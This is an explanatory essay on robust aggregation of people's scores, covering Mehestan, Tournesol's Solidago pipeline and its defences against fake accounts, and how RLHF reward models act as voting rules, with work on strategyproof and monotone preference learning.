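Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan on 150 simulated voters and 300 items, with 20 random seeds. They drew true scores from a normal distribution and gave each voter a random scale and shift. They varied the density, the probability that a voter scored a given item, from 2.5 to 20 percent. To make the gaps less random, they deleted the scores that half the voters gave the best fifth of the items and the scores that the other half gave the worst fifth. They then measured the correlation between each algorithm's output and the true scores.

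Without malicious voters, Mehestan came close to the true scores at the higher densities, while the median of normalised ballots did not and the median of raw scores did even worse. At the lowest densities, however, the median of normalised ballots did better than Mehestan. Two voters have on average about 0.13 items in common at a density of 2.5 percent, compared with about eight at 20 percent, so at the lower density there is almost no data for working out a common scale.

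The sparse unanimity theorem does not cover this simulation, although Allouah and colleagues describe the good results as what sparse unanimity guarantees. At most about 30 voters scored each item, whereas N₀ would be far more than a billion because the smallest gap among 300 random scores is so tiny. The simulation's high correlation is therefore better evidence than the theorem that Mehestan can be useful with realistic numbers of voters.

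In a second test, the density was 10 percent and malicious voters all submitted the same random scores for every item. Honest voters scored about 8 percent of the items, so malicious voters outnumbered them on a typical item if a tenth of all voters were malicious. Mehestan with L = 0.1 withstood the attack better than Mehestan without a cap, and the cap reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest. Scores chosen to do the most damage would be a harder test.

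### Solidago's changes to Mehestan

Solidago, the software that scores videos on Tournesol, has six modules. They compute trust scores, turn trust into voting rights, infer each voter's scores from their comparisons, put those scores on a common scale, aggregate them, and convert the results to a display scale from −100 to 100.

The fourth module adapts Mehestan. The original may have to go through every pair of items for every pair of voters, which is too slow for Tournesol's server, a machine with four processor cores and no graphics card. Most voters are also too inactive for Mehestan's guarantees to apply. Hoang and colleagues therefore choose 100 calibration voters, those who have compared the most videos among voters with a trust score of at least 0.1. Solidago puts these voters' scores on a common scale and fits everyone else's scores to it.

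The other three changes are smaller. Solidago skips the initial normalisation because Tournesol's voters all compare videos on the same scale from −10 to 10. It compares two voters' scales using QrMed instead of Mehestan's plain average, so that a few noisy ratios have less effect. It also tracks the uncertainty of every score. A voter whose score is uncertain by Δ exerts about 71 percent of their full pull on the result when it is Δ away from that score, and nearly all of it when the result is much further away.

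Solidago's use of calibration voters probably makes it less secure than Mehestan. Allouah and colleagues warn that methods built on a reference group are usually not Lipschitz resilient, because the result can jump when the group changes. A voter who makes enough comparisons to enter Solidago's top 100 pushes another voter out. Hoang and colleagues prove that the aggregation formulas are resilient but acknowledge that they have no security guarantee for the whole pipeline.

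Solidago also corrects for people's tendency to rate mostly videos they consider good. A video that nobody has rated gets a zero by default, so without a correction it would look as good as the average rated video. Solidago shifts all scores until 15 percent of the rated ones lie below zero. This amounts to assuming that 15 percent of Tournesol's rated videos are less worth recommending than a random YouTube video. Hoang and colleagues chose this figure partly because it spread the displayed scores well.

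### Favouring consensus

To combine voters' scores for a video, Solidago aims at the 20 percent quantile, the score that a fifth of voters fall below. It keeps QrMed's spring and sets L = 0.1, but a voter who wants a higher result pulls with only a quarter of the force of one who wants a lower result. (The printed formula has the two weights the wrong way round and would give the 80 percent quantile. The proof in the appendix has them right.)

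Suppose ten voters with full voting rights and no uncertainty all give a video a 1. Their combined upward force is 2.5, and the video gets 0.25, which Tournesol displays as 24. If seven voters give another video a 2 and three give it a −2, the three outweigh the seven, and the video gets −0.125, displayed as −12. An ordinary median would rank the second video higher. Hoang and colleagues varied the quantile on 484 heavily compared videos and found that politicised videos, and those on polarising topics such as meat consumption, were among the videos whose rank depended most on the quantile.

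This rule lets a minority block a video. That seems reasonable when deciding what to recommend widely, but it would be harder to defend when blocking also does harm.

Tournesol recommends only videos with a displayed score of at least 20. Hoang and colleagues calculate that a video needs at least three voters to reach that score, but they assume each voter pulls the score up with full force. If each voter pulls with a quarter of that force, the video needs nine voters.

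### Limiting fake accounts

A cap on each voter's influence offers little protection against someone who opens a thousand accounts. Solidago therefore gives each voter a trust score between 0 and 1. Voters whose email domain makes mass registration difficult, such as who.int, start with a trust of 1, and everyone else starts with 0. Voters can then vouch for each other:

trust of v = min{1, starting trust of v + β × Σᵤ (trust of u) / (5 + number of people u vouches for)},

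where the sum runs over the people who vouch for v, and β = 0.8. A fully trusted voter who vouches for one person gives them 0.13. If they vouch for five people, each gets 0.08, and if they vouch for a thousand fake accounts, the total is still just under 0.8.

The fake accounts can vouch for more fake accounts, but each round passes on at most 80 percent of the trust (β = 0.8). The total is therefore at most 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = β/(1 − β) = 4. Hoang and colleagues prove that a voter's vouches cannot change the total trust in the system by more than four times that voter's own trust.

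Solidago gives even untrusted voters some influence. For each video, it raises the voting rights of the least trusted voters until the increases add up to 2 plus a tenth of the total trust of everyone who compared the video, or until everyone has a full vote. A thousand untrusted accounts on a video nobody else has compared therefore share two votes. Even if they all pushed its score as far as they could, they would move it by only 0.2, displayed as 19.6, just short of the threshold for recommendation.

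A dishonest voter with a trusted email address is more dangerous. Their own trust of 1, up to 4 from vouching, and the allowance for untrusted accounts could give them up to 7.5 votes on such a video. Under the 20 percent quantile, these votes could raise the video's displayed score to at most 18, which is not quite enough to get it recommended, but they could lower the score to −60.

### Tests and deployment

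Hoang and colleagues tested Solidago on 30 simulated voters and 50 videos, with 100 random seeds. Trustworthy voters had broadly similar preferences, and untrustworthy voters had the opposite ones. With a small L, the results correlated positively with the trustworthy voters' preferences even when those voters were, apparently, a minority. (The paper has "majority of trustworthy users", which seems to be a slip.) When most voters were trustworthy, a larger L gave more accurate results.

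The test was favourable to Solidago, because only trustworthy voters could start with a trusted email address. It also used QrMed for the final scores, so it did not test the 20 percent quantile. In another simulation, with 100 videos, results got worse when voters mostly compared videos they liked, especially if L was so small that Mehestan hardly rescaled anyone's scores.

By September 2024, a year after Solidago went live on Tournesol, more than 10,000 active voters had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos. Several active voters told Hoang and colleagues that the new scores reflected their judgments much better, but the team did not survey voters systematically. An update took 40 minutes, so voters could not immediately see the effect of a comparison.

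Each comparison involves two videos, so the average video had appeared in about 11 comparisons, often several by the same person. This is far below the 1,280 voters per item that Theorem 3 requires even in the four-item example. Most pairs of voters probably also had fewer than two videos in common. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that Tournesol's scores would recover even a unanimous opinion.

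Collaborative filtering could fill the gaps by estimating a voter's missing scores from those of people with similar tastes. Solidago does not use it for security reasons, and lets voters influence only the videos they have compared. *Robust Collaborative Filtering*, an EPFL student project that builds on Mehestan, aims to develop a version with a provable limit on how much each voter can influence what others see.

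## What the results mean for aggregating values in AI alignment

Developers of language models collect judgments much as Tournesol does. They show people two responses to a prompt, ask which is better, and get conflicting answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives every response a score, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons is therefore a kind of vote.

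### The voting rule inside RLHF

The usual reward model, which follows Bradley and Terry, assumes that a person prefers response y to response z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). It picks the rewards that make the recorded comparisons most probable. In the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that this resembles the Borda voting rule. With unlimited data and a separate reward for each response, the model ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a random voter prefers the response to a random competitor.

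Suppose three of five voters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. C might be a clumsy paraphrase of B. A is preferred to each of the other responses by 60 percent of voters. Only 40 percent prefer B to A, but everyone prefers B to C, so B averages 70 percent and gets the highest reward even though most voters prefer A. Without C, A would have won. Near-copies like C are common in RLHF because a language model often produces many versions of the same answer.

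A's supporters can also win by lying. If two of the three claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 50 percent and A comes first. Many developers would get A anyway, because they replace the individual labels for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. This apparent data cleaning changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win.

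The match with Borda is exact only in the idealised setting. A real reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so its parameters link the scores of different responses. Halpern and colleagues report that the model can therefore rank two responses the wrong way round even when every voter agrees about them, which the Borda count never does. They also stress that the trained language model is what ultimately matters, and training can turn a small gap in reward into a large difference in how often a response appears.

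In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) also describe the loss function as a "hidden ballot", but they cite a warning from Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig against applying voting theorems directly to language models. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a practically endless range of responses and changes as the data come in. Classical impossibility theorems are therefore a reason for caution about RLHF, but they don't determine what it can do.

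### What strategyproofness costs

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies RLHF when the labelers, who act as voters, want to steer the final model. Each of k voters compares n fixed pairs of responses. A voter's reward for a response is a weighted sum of the response's known features, such as length or politeness, and only the voter knows the weights. The developer wants the policy (the rule for choosing responses) with the highest average reward across voters.

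Under the Bradley–Terry model, an honest voter whose reward is 0.5 higher for y than for z picks y only 62 percent of the time. Picking y every time counts as exaggeration, because someone with a much stronger preference would answer that way. Kleine Buening and colleagues define lying as answering according to false weights, partly to distinguish it from correcting one's own noisy answers.

They first show that existing methods are not strategyproof. In one example, two voters have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has features (3/4, 0). A method that adds up the rewards chooses a, which gives each voter 1/2. If the first voter reports (1, −1) instead, the method chooses b, which gives the first voter 3/4 and the second nothing.

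One voter can do far more damage by claiming to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose nine voters have weights (1, 0) and a tenth has (−1, 0), while option a has features (1, 0) and option b has (0, 1). If everyone is honest, a wins with a total of 8. If the tenth voter reports (−1, 9), b gets 9 and wins, although its true value to every voter is zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic voter can in this way reduce the average reward from nearly the maximum to nearly zero. The method they analyse, Pessimistic Social Welfare, fails for the same reason as the mean.

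By an argument based on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method must either follow one voter or choose between two fixed options. Suppose each of ten voters has a favourite response worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, and one further response is worth 0.99 to all ten. Following any one voter gives a total of 1, while the compromise gives 9.9. In general, with k voters, a strategyproof method's average reward can be as low as 1/k of the optimum, however much data it has. According to the paper's abstract, any such method "must perform k-times worse", but the paper's theorem concerns the worst case, and the loss is smaller when voters mostly agree.

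### The pessimistic median

To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and relax strategyproofness slightly. Their pessimistic median algorithm estimates each voter's weights and draws a region around each estimate that very probably contains the true weights. It computes the coordinate-wise median for every combination of one point from each region, then selects the policy whose worst-case reward across these medians is highest.

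The main assumption is that the developer can raise or lower the average value of any feature without affecting the others, so the averages that policies can achieve form a box. If the estimates are perfect, the best policy then sets each feature to its upper limit when its median weight is positive and to its lower limit when that weight is negative. This amounts to a separate yes-or-no vote on each feature, so a voter who wants more of a feature has no reason to vote for less.

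Errors in the estimates leave voters a small incentive to lie. With d features and n comparisons, the most a voter can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve it. This guarantee also requires the comparisons to be informative about every policy a lie could produce, whereas guarantees for ordinary RLHF usually require good data only about the best policy.

If voters are honest, the policy falls short of the optimum by at most roughly √(d/k) + k√(d/n). With ten features (d) and 1,000 voters (k), the first term is 0.1, but the second falls to 0.1 only if each voter makes a billion comparisons (n), even ignoring constants, logarithms and gaps in the data. The method may do much better than this upper bound, but the bound gives a developer little assurance.

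The first term also seems to require that preferences are spread fairly symmetrically, so that the median approaches the mean as voters are added. Suppose 60 percent of voters give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 40 percent give it −0.9. The median is 0.1, so the policy maximises the feature, but the mean is −0.3, so minimising it would be better on average. Adding more voters in the same proportions doesn't bring the median closer to the mean.

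Licchavi also infers vectors from people's answers and combines them using something close to a coordinate-wise median. But it assumes that a voter wants the model's parameters to be close to a target. Kleine Buening and colleagues make the more realistic assumption that a voter wants a high reward from the final policy. They also limit the absolute gain from lying instead of a ratio.

Both guarantees depend on splitting one decision into many one-dimensional votes. Licchavi requires a loss function with a separate term for each parameter, and the pessimistic median requires features that a policy can adjust independently. Language models probably meet neither condition. For example, a longer response tends to contain both more detail and more mistakes.

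### From Tournesol's comparisons to language models

Tournesol's own method for turning comparisons into scores has also led to work on language models. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, extended the Bradley–Terry model to voters who say how much better one item is. If items a and b have scores θₐ and θᵦ, the probability of an answer r, which is positive when it favours a, is proportional to

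f(r) × exp(r(θₐ − θᵦ)),

where f describes how people compare two equally good items. If the only possible answers are −1 and 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Fageot and colleagues prove that the method is monotone, meaning that changing a comparison in an item's favour never lowers that item's score. If answers are bounded, one comparison also has only a limited effect on the scores.

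However, an item that nobody has compared always gets a score of zero. A language model needs scores for new responses, so it has to infer them from features, and monotonicity can then fail. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Item a has features (1, 0), b has (2, 0) and c has (0, 1). A voter who prefers a to b pushes the weight on the first feature down. If the weight falls from 0 to −0.5, b's score drops to −1, but a's score also drops, to −0.5, and a now ranks below c, which the voter never mentioned. A voter who notices this may start answering tactically.

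In this example, a still gains on b. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues prove in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) that this holds more generally. If a method has settled at a well-defined minimum of its loss, adding a comparison that favours A over B, with a very small weight, does not lower A's score relative to B's. The result covers generalized Bradley–Terry models and direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It doesn't cover every variant of DPO.

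Training a model on a comparison can still lower the preferred response's score. Bareilles and colleagues trained six Llama models on a public set of comparisons and found that individual training steps sometimes lowered the score of the preferred response and sometimes raised that of the rejected one. They could rule this out under a condition on a matrix with a row for every possible response, but they think language models are very unlikely to meet it. Fageot and colleagues, however, guarantee monotonicity for simpler features, such as which YouTube channel a video belongs to.

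Monotonicity is a much weaker property than strategyproofness. The mean is monotone, because raising a report never lowers it, but a single voter can move it anywhere.

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, February 2026) introduced SCoRa, the latest method in this line. SCoRa combines comparisons with ratings by treating each rating as a comparison with an imaginary item, whose score it learns from the data. In simulations with 100 items, a mix of the two did best when accuracy mattered most for the top items and the ratings determined which items to compare. In one such test, the weighted correlation with the true scores rose from about 0.6 with either kind of data alone to over 0.9 with both. When the simulation chose items at random and weighted them equally, mixing had no advantage.

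SCoRa is also Lipschitz resilient, but it bounds the effect of each rating or comparison, whereas Mehestan bounds the effect of each voter. A malicious voter who enters 1,000 ratings could have up to 1,000 times the effect allowed for a single rating, so a platform would still need a rule like Mehestan's to limit each person's influence.

Most of this work now takes place outside EPFL. Three of the four people who wrote the 2023 paper listed EPFL as an affiliation, but nobody did on either of the 2025 papers. On the SCoRa paper, only Oscar Villemaud and Matthias Grossglauser list EPFL. Guerraoui did not co-write any of these four papers.

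### Objections to aggregating values this way

Equal force does not account for how strongly people care. In the earlier example, the median favors the 60 percent of voters who barely care over the 40 percent who care a lot. El-Mhamdi and colleagues defend equal force as a form of "one voter, one vote". A rule that gave more weight to strong feelings would also reward people for overstating them.

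Comparisons also reveal little about how strongly people hold their preferences. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per voter can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per voter are enough under mild conditions, and the time people take to answer may also help. But these results assume honest voters, and a strategic voter could presumably fake a quick answer.

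The people who vote may also not represent the public. If 70 percent of a platform's volunteers hold a view that only 30 percent of the public shares, a strategyproof median will reflect the volunteers' view. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the voters are representative. Solidago may skew the electorate further, because it gives higher trust scores to people with certain institutional email addresses. Paid labelers are not a random sample of the public either. Bareilles and colleagues say that most labelers work in inhumane conditions, and they caution against using data from people who do.

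The most serious objection to voting on a model's parameters is that the value a person wants for one parameter depends on the values of the others. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by three parameters in turn, and three voters all want it to multiply by 4. Their personal models might be (4, 1, 1), (1, 4, 1) and (1, 1, 4), which behave identically. Yet the coordinate-wise median is (1, 1, 1), which multiplies by 1, and the geometric median is (2, 2, 2), which multiplies by 8.

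Large neural networks have the same ambiguity, since many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. The Licchavi experiment avoided much of the problem because it changed only the last layer of one pretrained model, where a parameter plays the same role for every voter. Licchavi's pull towards the shared model may also help keep the personal models comparable. Even with both, a person could not have an opinion about an individual parameter.

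### Voting on principles

People have opinions about principles, and AI companies already train models on written principles, which the companies mostly write themselves. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and OpenAI published a revised Model Spec in October. An and Du point out that a constitution is itself the result of a social choice, and ask "whose principles, which conflicts, and what tie-breakers?" They list how a divided society should choose and update such principles as an open problem.

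As examples of experiments with public participation, Halpern and colleagues cite *Collective Constitutional AI*, a 2024 paper on aligning a language model with public input, and the Habermas machine, an AI mediator that helps groups find common ground.

Sparse voting could suit such an exercise. Each participant would score a handful of proposed principles, and a rule like Mehestan would combine the scores. This would avoid the problem with parameters, but separate votes on related principles can contradict each other. Suppose three people vote on whether a model should answer a question exactly when it is lawful, whether a particular question is lawful, and whether the model should answer it. The first votes yes on all three. The second accepts the principle but thinks the question is unlawful, so votes against answering. The third thinks the question is lawful but rejects the principle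 and votes against answering. Majorities therefore accept the principle and consider the question lawful, but a majority also votes against answering it.

Each participant's answers are consistent, but separate majorities accept the principle, consider the question lawful and want the model to refuse. The coordinate-wise median gives the same contradictory result, and the geometric median gives two thirds, two thirds and one third, which aren't yes-or-no answers. The participants would need another rule, or an editor, to decide which of the three majority decisions to overturn.
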